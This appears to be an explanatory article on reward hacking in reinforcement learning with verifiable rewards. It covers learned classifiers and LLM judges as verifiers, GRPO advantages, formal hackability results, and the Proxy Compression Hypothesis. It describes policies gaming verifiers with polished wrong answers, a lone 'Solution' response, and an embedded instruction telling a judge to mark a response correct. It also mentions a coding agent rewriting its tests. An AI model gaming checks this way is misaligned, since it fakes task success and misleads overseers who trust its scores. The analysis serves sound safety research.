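# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when a learned classifier supplies a single score

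## How does RLVR work, and when does a classifier supply the reward?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises. The model writes answers, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the well-scored answers more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of training, introduced the term. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second neural network, the reward model, learns from human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer. RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach popular. Most open reasoning models now rely on it, according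 to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

For many tasks, no program can decide whether an answer is right, so trainers use a classifier, another trained model that reads the response and returns a single number. Training uses that number as it would use the result of an exact comparison. But the classifier makes mistakes, and the language model can learn to produce responses that trigger them, which is one form of reward hacking.

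### One problem, one training step

An RLVR training problem might be a geometry question whose answer is 90°. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability π_θ(y | x) to each possible response y given a prompt x, where θ stands for the model's parameters. The trainer samples a group of responses to the problem, say eight. A verifier, the program or model that scores responses, compares each one with a stored reference answer and returns a reward r of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. In this example, the verifier accepts two of the eight.

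Training now has to turn eight numbers into a change of parameters. The quantity to raise is the expected reward J(θ), the average of r over responses that the policy samples. Its gradient has a convenient form, which follows from the identity ∇π = π ∇log π:

∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

Here E is the average over sampled responses, ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, and ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of the response y fastest. The equation gives the policy gradient. Each sampled response pushes the parameters towards making that response more likely, in proportion to its reward. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so the trainer does not need access to the verifier's inner workings.

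In practice trainers replace the raw reward with an advantage, which measures how far a response's reward lies above or below some baseline. A baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes it less noisy. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a separate network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which takes the baseline from the group itself:

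A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

G is the number of responses in the group (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments), r_i is the reward of response i, and A_i is its advantage. The mean and standard deviation are computed over the whole group. In the geometry example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two accepted responses each get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six rejected ones about −0.58. All tokens in a response get the same advantage, so the update raises the probability of every token in an accepted response, including those in any faulty step on the way to the answer, and lowers the probability of every token in a rejected one.

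If the verifier gives all eight responses the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages when nearly all the responses get the same reward.

Two devices keep the policy from moving too far. GRPO clips the update, which limits how much one batch of samples can shift the probability of any token. It also charges the policy for drifting from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. *Tulu 3* used PPO, but its objective has the same two parts, a reward and a charge for drift:

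maximise E[ v(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

In this formula, v is the verifier's reward, which *Tulu 3* set to 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, and π_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence. Information about whether an answer is right enters only through the reward, not through the clipping or the KL penalty, so a wrong response that the verifier accepts would receive the same +1.73 as a right one.

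### Rule-based verifiers and why trainers look beyond them

A rule-based verifier for mathematics extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and checks whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. To make extraction easy, the *DeepSeek-R1* recipe required the policy to put its answer in a set format, such as inside a box, and added a separate reward for following the format. For programming problems, a compiler and test cases check the response. *Tulu 3* extended the idea to instructions with checkable constraints, using a verification function for each type of constraint.

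The main attraction of a rule-based checker is that acceptance is usually good evidence that the answer is correct. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rules wherever possible because they resist manipulation. That is a fair description of a good checker on a well-posed problem, but not of every checker in use. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics verifiers in which one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports that, in controlled settings much simpler than full language-model training, realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls let optimisation reach high reward with low correctness.

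Rules more often make the opposite error, rejecting correct answers in unfamiliar forms. Suppose one of the six rejected responses to the geometry problem ended in "0.5π", which is 90° in radians. It would receive −0.58, and the update would make a correct solution less likely. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists "0.5π" and "90°", along with "3 hours" and "180 minutes", as equivalent answers that hand-written rules fail to match. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of about 4,000 expert-level science and mathematics questions for testing verifiers, includes chemistry cases such as "NaCl" and "sodium chloride".

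How much a trainer gains by switching from rules to a learned model depends on whether rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones does more harm. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared several checkers on 750 responses to 250 mathematics problems. The most conservative rule-based checker recognised only 10.1% of the correct answers, while the best rule-based checker recognised 68.4% and accepted no wrong ones. A learned reward model, with every score of 1 or more counted as acceptance, recognised 91.7% of the correct answers but also accepted 46.4% of the wrong ones. Raising its threshold to 7 cut the wrong acceptances to 18.1%, but the model then recognised only 62.4% of the correct answers, fewer than the best rule-based checker. The benchmark puts rules at a disadvantage because its makers picked half of the problems for answer formats that rule-based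 checkers handle badly. On more ordinary mathematics data, Huang and colleagues found that rules recognised 86% of correct answers on average.

Many tasks lack an exact check. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides them into two groups. Some questions have a free-form reference answer, and a reward model judges whether the response matches it. Others, such as creative writing, have no definite right answer, and the reward model sees only the question and the response. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) applied RLVR to a range of subjects with free-form references, some written by experts and others taken from existing text or generated by language models. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar spread into medicine, science and open-ended writing, where the verifier is often a language model that applies a written list of criteria.

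Trainers can also combine the two kinds of check. In the hybrid design that Huang and colleagues studied, a model checks only the responses that the rules reject, so it can overturn a rejection but not an acceptance. This recovers the correct answer "0.5π", but it also lets the policy earn reward from any response that the model wrongly accepts.

### How a learned verifier arrives at its number

A discriminative verifier outputs its judgement directly. In the simplest design, a network reads the text and its last layer produces one real number z, the logit. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) then maps z to a value between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 3 becomes about 0.95. The trainer can use this value as the reward, or compare it with a threshold and give a reward of 1 or 0. A language model that replies with a single word works similarly. If z is the logit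 for "correct" minus the logit for "incorrect", then σ(z) is the probability of "correct" when those are the only two options. Huang and colleagues class xVerify, a family of models fine-tuned for verification, as discriminative because its models give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning.

A generative verifier, often called a large language model (LLM) judge, writes text, usually a chain of reasoning followed by a verdict such as "yes" or "no". A short program converts the verdict to 1 or 0, which discards any doubt expressed in the reasoning. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* retains some of that doubt by using the verifier's confidence as the reward, so a less confident "yes" receives a smaller reward.

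Preference-trained reward models come from RLHF and learn from pairs of responses. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, gives the probability that a judge prefers response y_c to response y_r as

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here r(x, y) is the score that the network assigns to response y to prompt x. Training minimises −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) over a set of labelled pairs, which pushes the score of the preferred response, y_c, above that of the other, y_r. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. The score therefore has no natural zero and no built-in threshold between correct and incorrect, which is why Tao and colleagues had to try several thresholds. GRPO works well with such scores because it subtracts the group mean, which cancels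 any constant added to the whole group. *DeepSeekMath* mentions the fit between group comparison and reward models as an advantage of the algorithm. Its own GRPO runs used scores from a learned reward model, whose training labels came from rule-based judgements of the answers.

These verifiers also differ in their inputs. Li and colleagues define a verifier as a function of the question, the response and the reference answer that returns 1 if the response and reference agree and 0 if they do not. Discriminative and generative verifiers in RLVR commonly work this way, so they only have to compare the two. Some receive only the extracted final answer, while others receive the full response, including the reasoning. A preference-trained reward model normally receives the prompt and the response, and has to judge quality without a reference. However, the type of model does not determine whether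 it has a reference. The reward model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* uses one where it exists, and an LLM judge scoring an essay may have none.

"Verifiable" is a weaker claim when a learned model does the checking. A rule accepts an answer when it has a stated relation to the reference, and anyone can read and rerun the rule, whereas a learned verifier accepts an answer when a function fitted to training examples gives this new input a high score. Providing a reference answer narrows the question but does not make the match exact. Formally, using a learned verifier returns training to the RLHF objective, because it brings back the learned reward model that RLVR had removed. Early RLVR work was somewhat wary of learned rewards. *Tulu 3* tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward and found that the verifiable reward worked better alone. *DeepSeek-R1* excluded neural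 reward models from its reasoning tasks because its developers had seen policies hack them in large-scale training.

Exact checks also have limits. Gupta and Joshi give the example of Lean, which checks formal proofs. Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

Any verifier's score is a proxy reward, which training maximises in place of the true reward, the quantity the designers care about. In mathematics, designers usually choose the correctness of the final answer as the true reward. But Gupta and Joshi observe that if the designers want valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a verifier error.

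Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of how the two can conflict. Write J_1(π) for the expected proxy reward of a policy π and J_2(π) for its expected true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′)

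Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner values the second outcome twice as highly. The definition requires only that such a pair of policies exists, not that a particular training run will move from the better policy to the worse. In the sense that matters for training, reward hacking is that movement, in which optimisation raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

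In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) apply the definition to a verifier that returns 0 or 1. They define an accepted error as a response that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task, and the hacked share as the fraction of accepted responses that are accepted errors. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. The expected proxy reward is then the probability of acceptance, and the expected true reward is that probability multiplied by one minus the hacked share.

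A hypothetical example shows the difference between an accepted error and reward hacking. Suppose that during training the classifier's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 80%, while the share of accepted responses that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%. Correct responses fall from 45% of the total to 40%, so the policy has hacked its reward. If the wrong share had risen only to 30%, correct responses would have increased to 56%. Accepted errors would still have grown from 5% of all responses to 24%, but the true reward would have improved. Some studies also call this case "reward hacking", and Moya and colleagues call each accepted error a hack.

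A policy can also obtain undeserved reward by altering the verifier itself. A coding agent with write access to its test files, for example, might change the tests so that any program passes. Gupta and Joshi put such access in a separate category from wrong references, faulty answer extraction and errors by the checker or judge. The older literature calls this reward tampering, as opposed to reward gaming, which leaves the process that produces the reward intact. Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other bad outcome. It is clear enough in engineering terms, because restricting the policy's access to files protects the tests but doesn't stop a classifier from misjudging text. Even a response that tells an LLM judge to mark it as correct counts as gaming, because it leaves the judge's code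 and parameters unchanged.

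## What is lost when a response is reduced to one number?

A response can be right or wrong, well or badly argued, concise or padded. A verifier's score may depend on all of these qualities, but the training algorithm receives only the score. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey covering language models, image generators and agents, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that reducing such qualities to one score is a basic cause of reward hacking. They call this the Proxy Compression Hypothesis.

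### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues suppose that the true reward depends on many features of a response, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety, and they write z for the whole set. The true reward r* and the verifier's score e are then

r*(x, y) = f(z; x, y)

e(x, y) = C(z; x, y)

The function f combines the features as the designers would. The compression operator C keeps only some of the information in z. The survey attributes this loss to the limited capacity of reward models, to checks with only two possible results, and to context windows, which limit how much text a model can take in at once.

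C sorts the possible responses to a prompt into equivalence classes, sets whose members all receive the same score. In the survey's example, a flawed verifier gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 creates at most two classes per prompt, however many responses the policy could write.

The hypothesis combines compression with two other forces. In optimisation amplification, training pushes the policy towards responses with high scores but low true reward when these are easier to produce than good ones. In evaluator–policy co-adaptation, the evaluator changes along with the policy, and the two develop the same blind spots. If the classifier stays fixed, only the policy adapts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) distinguishes this case from co-adaptation.

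Ordinary RLVR with exact checks already loses some information about a response, and a learned classifier adds errors of its own. A program that compares final answers ignores the steps that led to them, so a policy can guess an answer and invent the reasoning. Wang and colleagues call this process–outcome decoupling.

### Four responses to one problem

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a mathematics problem: a sound proof, a correct guess, a plainly wrong answer, and a wrong answer with fluent, convincing reasoning. The designers want valid reasoning as well as a right answer, and they consider the last response the worst because it is the most likely to mislead a reader. The table gives invented rewards for each response, with the GRPO advantages in brackets.

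| Response | True reward | Exact answer check | Classifier score | Classifier score cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proof | 1.0 (+1.60) | 1 (+1.00) | 0.9 (+0.76) | 1 (+0.58) |
| Lucky guess | 0.4 (+0.06) | 1 (+1.00) | 0.9 (+0.76) | 1 (+0.58) |
| Plain wrong answer | 0.1 (−0.71) | 0 (−1.00) | 0.1 (−1.68) | 0 (−1.73) |
| Fluent wrong answer | 0.0 (−0.96) | 0 (−1.00) | 0.7 (+0.15) | 1 (+0.58) |

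The four responses form six pairs. The exact check orders four pairs correctly but ties the proof with the guess and the two wrong answers with each other. The classifier's raw score also orders four pairs correctly, but it ties the proof with the guess and wrongly ranks the fluent error above the plain one. Cutting the score at 0.5 leaves only two pairs in the right order, with three tied and one reversed.

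These losses affect training through the advantage. Two responses to the same prompt with equal scores get equal advantages, even if their quality differs. The lucky guess and the proof both get +0.76. The fluent error is the worst response in the group but gets +0.15, so the update makes it more likely. Sampling more groups would not restore the lost distinctions, because the classifier would produce the same ties and the same reversal each time.

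The KL-penalised objective from the previous section shows what a tie does in the long run. The policy that maximises it is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Two responses with the same reward have the same exponential factor, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes the proof 10% of the time, the lucky guess 40%, and each wrong answer 25%. Its average true reward is 0.285. With the exact check and a very small β, the optimal policy almost never gives a wrong answer, but it still writes the lucky guess four times as often as the proof. Its average true reward is 0.52, whereas training on the true reward would bring it close to 1.

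In this case, the policy misses almost half of the possible reward because of the tie, but this is not reward hacking, since the true reward has risen. Hacking would require something to move the policy from proofs towards guesses. The answer check would not prevent that shift, because both responses score 1.

### Omitted requirements and wrong judgements

The lucky guess and the fluent error expose different faults. Wahi uses "proxy error" for both requirements the evaluator omits and requirements it tries to measure but assesses incorrectly. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether a verifier that did its assigned task perfectly would have given the same score. If the task is to compare final answers, a perfect verifier would still give the lucky guess full marks, because the task doesn't include checking the reasoning, but it would not give the fluent wrong answer 0.7.

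The two faults need different fixes. Training the classifier on more examples of matching and non-matching answers might lower the 0.7 to 0.1, but the guess would still score as well as the proof. Telling those two apart requires checking the reasoning, which a classifier might do badly.

Leaving something out can also reverse an ordering, as in Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot example. In the table, the omission causes only ties because every right answer is worth more than every wrong one.

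Wahi describes a production system that automatically revised its own prompt. One revision raised the share of outputs whose rationales passed an LLM judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge was supposed to assess the rationales, but its verdict depended heavily on their wording. One incident is little evidence of how often this happens, and this one involved prompt revision rather than training.

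### Why almost any imperfect reward is hackable

The exact check in the table never ranks a worse response above a better one, but it can rank policies wrongly, because a policy usually produces a mixture of responses. One policy gives the sound proof 60% of the time and the plain wrong answer 40%. It scores 0.6 on the check and has a true reward of 0.64. Another gives the lucky guess 80% of the time and the plain wrong answer 20%. It scores 0.8, but its true reward is only 0.34. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

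Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation. Their argument is easiest to see with a single prompt and three possible responses. A policy is then three probabilities that add up to 1, which makes it a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for a policy that always gives the same response. The expected reward is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y)

which is linear in the probabilities. Policies with the same expected reward therefore lie on a straight line across the triangle, and the lines for different values are parallel. A reward that is not constant has one uphill direction, the same everywhere in the triangle.

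The true reward has an uphill direction as well. Call the proxy's direction u_1 and the true reward's u_2, both of length 1, and let φ be the angle between them. From any point inside the triangle, take a small step in the direction u_1 − u_2. The proxy reward changes in proportion to

u_1 · (u_1 − u_2) = 1 − cos φ

and the true reward in proportion to

u_2 · (u_1 − u_2) = cos φ − 1

Unless φ is zero, the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls. The same argument holds with more responses, where the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape.

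For tasks with many steps, Skalse and colleagues replace the response probabilities with discounted visit counts, which measure how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Expected reward is linear in these counts too. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current step. The set of policies must contain an open subset, meaning that for at least one policy in the set, all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities are also in the set. On such a set, any unhackable pair of non-trivial rewards must be equivalent.

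A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, so it has no uphill direction. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, so their uphill directions coincide. For a single prompt, equivalence means that the proxy equals a times the true reward plus b, for constants a > 0 and b. The paper's abstract mentions only the exception for constant rewards, but the theorem also allows equivalent rewards. Any other pair of rewards is hackable over the set of all stochastic policies. Restricting attention to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because those sets also contain open subsets.

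For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as at least two of the policies have different visit counts. For example, if a policy had to give the same response every time, the exact check in the table would be unhackable, because it would produce ties but no reversals.

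Their cleaning robot example shows how much such a proxy can leave out. If cleaning each of the three rooms is worth 1, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that gives every room 1 is also unhackable when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is really worth 3, this proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom higher than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1), although the kitchen alone is worth more (3 against 2.5).

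A language model fits neither case neatly. It samples its responses at random, but it has far fewer parameters than possible responses, so the policies it can represent do not fill an open region and the theorem does not strictly apply. The argument about directions still works locally. Wherever the gradients of the two expected rewards are non-zero and point in different directions, some small change to the parameters raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

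Training can instead take a short step along the proxy's gradient. This changes the true reward in proportion to cos φ, which is positive whenever the angle φ is less than 90°. For a single prompt, cos φ is the correlation between the two rewards across the possible responses. In the four-response example, it is 0.83 for the exact check, 0.58 for the classifier's raw score and 0.41 for the score cut at 0.5. A short step along the gradient of any of the three would improve the policy, but by less as the correlation falls.

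Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, since it counts even a trivial loss of true reward as hacking. They suggest a looser version that ignores disagreements where the true rewards differ by less than some margin ε.

### When one number is enough

In the equations of the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, the true reward r* is also a single number, because the function f combines truthfulness, tone and safety into one value. Using a single number therefore cannot be the whole problem. The problem arises when C merges responses to which f assigns different values, or reverses their order.

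Wahi objects that a score can perfectly represent the ordering a task needs. His simplest case is a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, R + c. If c is 5, every score is 5 too high, but the ranking is correct. Best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, picks the same response as it would under the true reward. GRPO's advantages do not change either, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap as r* minus the proxy reward and describe kinds of hacking as ways of exploiting it. In Wahi's example the gap is −5 for every response, so there is nothing to exploit. Exploitation depends on how the error varies between responses to the same prompt.

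Hacking can also occur when no scores are tied. Wahi analyses an example with five possible outputs, in which the proxy gives each a different score but ranks two rare, poor outputs too high. As n grows, best-of-n selection first raises the expected true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68. The expected true reward then falls towards 0.10, because selection increasingly picks the worse of the two overrated outputs, which has the highest score.

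Best-of-n needs only the order of the responses, but training on expected reward also depends on the spacing between scores. Suppose an improved classifier gives the four responses in the table scores of 1, 0.95, 0.1 and 0, which is the correct order. A policy that always guesses scores 0.95 and has a true reward of 0.4. One that writes the proof 60% of the time and the fluent error 40% scores only 0.6 but has a true reward of 0.6. Training could therefore make the policy worse for a while as its score rises, but it would still end at the right policy, because always writing the proof gives the highest score.

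Trainers can also build a distinction they need into the number. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents, models that look up information before answering, with a reward that adds 0.25 times a measure of retrieval progress to the answer's score. Both the measure and the score lie between 0 and 1. The bonus separates attempts with similar answers, and an answer scoring 1 always beats an answer scoring 0, whatever the retrieval. But the bonus can reverse the order of partly correct answers. One that scores 0.3 with full retrieval progress gets 0.55 and beats one that scores 0.5 with none. When all the answers in a group score the same, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the 0.25. Differences in retrieval alone then set the advantages, as strongly as if the bonus had not been scaled down, and any error in the retrieval measure would have the same full effect.

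If the designers can consistently rank every response in a finite set, a suitable number always exists for each response, because they could use its rank. But this doesn't give them a way to compute the number from a new piece of text.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Researchers have debated single-number, or scalar, rewards in reinforcement learning more broadly. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They treat reward as a scalar and say that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They argue that even a simple reward might be enough if the environment is rich. For example, an agent that earned +1 for each round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to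 help and perhaps build a corporation.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that agents often face several conflicting objectives and should receive a vector of rewards, with one number for each objective. Their mathematical objection is that maximising a weighted sum can rule out some balanced responses. Suppose one response scores 1 for rigour and 0 for clarity, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme responses gets at least 0.5 and the balanced one gets 0.4, so the balanced response never scores highest, even if the designers prefer it.

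Taking the lower of the two scores solves this particular problem, because the balanced response then gets 0.4 and the others get 0. The result is still one number, so the example rules out weighted sums but not scalar rewards in general. Vamplew and colleagues also point to lexicographic preferences, in which any gain on the more important criterion outweighs every gain on the less important one. No scalar can represent such a preference when both criteria vary continuously. A scalar can represent it for a finite set of responses if the bonus for the less important criterion is smaller than the smallest difference in the more important one.

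Their practical objections matter more here. An agent that learns from separate rewards can adapt when priorities change, but one trained only on the total has to learn again. Separate rewards also make failures easier to diagnose, because developers can see which objective the agent sacrificed. In RLVR, if the total rose from 0.6 to 0.8, developers could not tell whether the answers or only their presentation had improved. Separate scores for correctness and clarity, such as rubric items, might let them tell the difference.

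Silver and colleagues use the pebble collector to show how much ability a modest reward could produce. Vamplew and colleagues see a safety risk in the same example and compare it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

Neither paper settles the case of a learned classifier. Silver and colleagues make a claim about the abilities that arise from pursuing a reward, which they distinguish from the older reward hypothesis, the conjecture that rewards can represent all goals. A policy that became very skilled at satisfying a faulty classifier would be consistent with their claim. Vamplew and colleagues show why keeping objectives separate can help, but separating the scores doesn't correct a classifier's errors. GRPO also needs one advantage per response, so a trainer who collects several scores still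 has to combine them before the update. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent trained on a scalar could in theory learn to handle several objectives internally, but they think it is more practical to design the agent to do so.

### A testable claim or an organising scheme?

Wang and colleagues sometimes call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimisation under information bottlenecks, and describe the eventual decline in quality under heavy optimisation as "a structural guarantee". The formal part of their hypothesis does not support such strong claims. It leaves the features in z unspecified and allows C to depend on the prompt and the response in any way. Every possible score can therefore be written as C(z; x, y), so no experiment could contradict the equation.

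Compression also does not always lead to hacking. Wahi cites an analysis of inference-time selection by Khalaf and colleagues in which imperfect proxies produced several patterns, including steady improvement. Defenders of the hypothesis could say that a score that keeps the full ordering, such as R + c, does not count as compressed, but "compression" would then mean little more than disagreement with the true reward. Skalse and colleagues had already shown that such disagreement makes hacking possible without making it certain.

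The hypothesis is more successful as a way of organising cases. Wang and colleagues sort hacks into four levels according to what the policy exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts that score the same as real reasoning, weaknesses of the judge, and the surrounding environment. The shortcuts directly exploit equivalence classes. The environmental cases fit the hypothesis less well, because an agent that rewrites its unit tests would succeed even if the original tests had captured every requirement.

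Parts of the account could be made testable. Wang and colleagues claim that policies move into blind spots because high scores are easier to obtain there. Researchers could measure before training how readily a model produces each kind of response within an equivalence class, then check whether the readily produced kinds take over. They could also train on scores that retain different numbers of distinctions, while holding the optimisation and the selection error constant. If coarser scores did not lead to worse true reward under those conditions, compression would be a poor explanation. The survey lists as its contributions a formalisation, a taxonomy, an analysis of how shortcuts grow into broader misalignment and a framework for detection and defence, none of which tests the account in this way. Wahi describes the hypothesis modestly, saying that it "organizes" reward hacking around its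 three forces.

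## How can a policy raise a classifier's score without doing the task better?

A classifier's score can be written as r(b, s), where b is the behaviour that matters for the task, such as reaching the right answer by valid steps, and s is the presentation (wording, length, layout and tone). Sometimes the classifier scores the same work higher when it is presented differently, so that r(b, s′) > r(b, s). The policy can then earn more reward by switching from s to s′ without improving b, and training reinforces that switch in the same way as an improvement in b.

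Suppose the policy chooses behaviour and presentation independently, with probabilities p(b) and q(s). Its expected reward is

J = Σ_b Σ_s p(b) · q(s) · r(b, s)

Given how well the policy currently does the task, the average score of presentation s is R(s) = Σ_b p(b) · r(b, s). Training shifts q, the policy's distribution over presentations, towards those with a higher R(s), unless R(s) is the same for every presentation the policy uses. This happens even if p(b) never changes.

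Presentation is often easier to learn than the task. Each problem has its own right answer, but a phrase that raises the score may work on every problem, so updates from different prompts reinforce each other. Presentation also tends to vary more within a group. If a policy solves a hard problem 2% of the time and writes in a polished style half the time, a group of eight responses will contain no correct answer about 85% of the time, but both styles more than 99% of the time. When every answer in a group is wrong, polish alone determines the advantages, and GRPO's scaling gives even a small polish bonus the same effect as a large one, as with the search agents' retrieval bonus. Wang and colleagues call surface traits that still affect a compressed score "survivor features".

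Polishing a wrong answer can raise the classifier's score, but it leaves the true reward unchanged. Reward hacking begins when the policy gives up some correctness to gain polish, for instance by spending a limited number of words on polish instead of checking. Suppose a right answer adds 0.7 to the score and polish adds 0.3. A policy that is always right but never polished averages 0.7, while one that is always polished but right only 60% of the time averages 0.72.

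### Presentation that helps the reader

Some presentation deserves reward because it makes a correct solution more useful, such as stating units, defining variables and putting the answer where a reader can find it. The true reward therefore also depends on both parts, r*(b, s). When the presentation changes from s to s′, the change in the classifier's score, r(b, s′) − r(b, s), is wrong only to the extent that it differs from the change in the true reward, r*(b, s′) − r*(b, s). If the task is only to decide whether a final answer matches a reference, the true reward doesn't change as long as the answer stays legible.

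Designers could test a presentation feature by changing it while keeping the work the same, then measuring whether readers follow the argument or catch mistakes more easily. The result may depend on whether the answer is right. A confident conclusion saves readers time if the answer is right but misleads them if it is wrong, whereas numbered steps may help them find the error.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy against a reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best result. Many of its responses were still good, with only small, harmless quirks such as excessive formatting. But when they searched for weaknesses in another reward model, they found that it gave high scores to text without punctuation, which is harder to read.

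### Why classifiers respond to presentation

A classifier learns to use whatever features help separate correct training responses from wrong ones. Suppose half of the training responses are correct, and a neat concluding sentence appears in 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. When the classifier can't determine whether an answer is right, the presence of such a sentence multiplies the odds of correctness by 0.9/0.3 = 3. This adds about 1.1 to the logit and raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.75, which is accurate for the training data. Once the policy ends every response with such a sentence, the sentence no longer helps distinguish correct responses from wrong ones, but a fixed classifier still raises the score for it. If the classifier could always determine correctness from the answer itself, the sentence would not have improved its predictions during training.

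The training objective does little to stop a classifier from ignoring relevant features. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) identifies the standard cross-entropy loss as one reason that image classifiers do this. It proposes an extended loss that encourages a network to use all the features relevant to the task.

The training data barely constrain the score on text unlike the training examples. In a simulated setting, Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed that set the order of the examples. A stronger reward model supplied the training labels and served as the standard of quality. They then trained a policy to find responses that the first model scored high and the second scored low. On every test prompt, the policy found a response that the first model rated above average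 and the stronger model rated far below average. The gap between the first and second models' scores was almost uncorrelated with quality on ordinary responses (−0.05), but a larger gap went with lower quality on the responses this policy found (−0.70).

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such failures because they rarely include the responses that cause them. If one test response in 100,000 consisted of the single word "Solution", a judge that accepted every such response would lose only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. But training against that judge would reward the response, so a policy that rarely produced it at first could learn to produce it on every prompt.

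### Too sensitive and too invariant

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a classifier fail. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two kinds. Let f be the classifier, O an oracle that always gives the true label, x an input that f classifies correctly, and x* a slightly changed version of x. Then x* is

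- a sensitivity-based example if f(x*) ≠ f(x) although O(x*) = O(x)
- an invariance-based example if f(x*) = f(x) although O(x*) ≠ O(x)

In the first case, the classifier reacts to a change that doesn't matter, as when r(b, s) changes with s. In the second, it misses a change that matters, as when a valid proof and a fabricated one get the same score. Jacobsen and colleagues found both faults in the same image networks.

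The same wrongly accepted response can show excessive sensitivity or excessive invariance, depending on which response it is compared with. Suppose a judge accepts a response that contains only the word "Solution". If the judge rejects a wrong solution but accepts this one word in its place, it is too sensitive, because both responses fail the task and the verdict should not change. The same response can also be produced by deleting everything after the heading of a correct solution. A judge that accepts both versions is too invariant, because theShortened one no longer contains an answer. These edits are larger than the small perturbations in the formal definitions, but the comparison shows why teaching a classifier to ignore presentation may not be enough.

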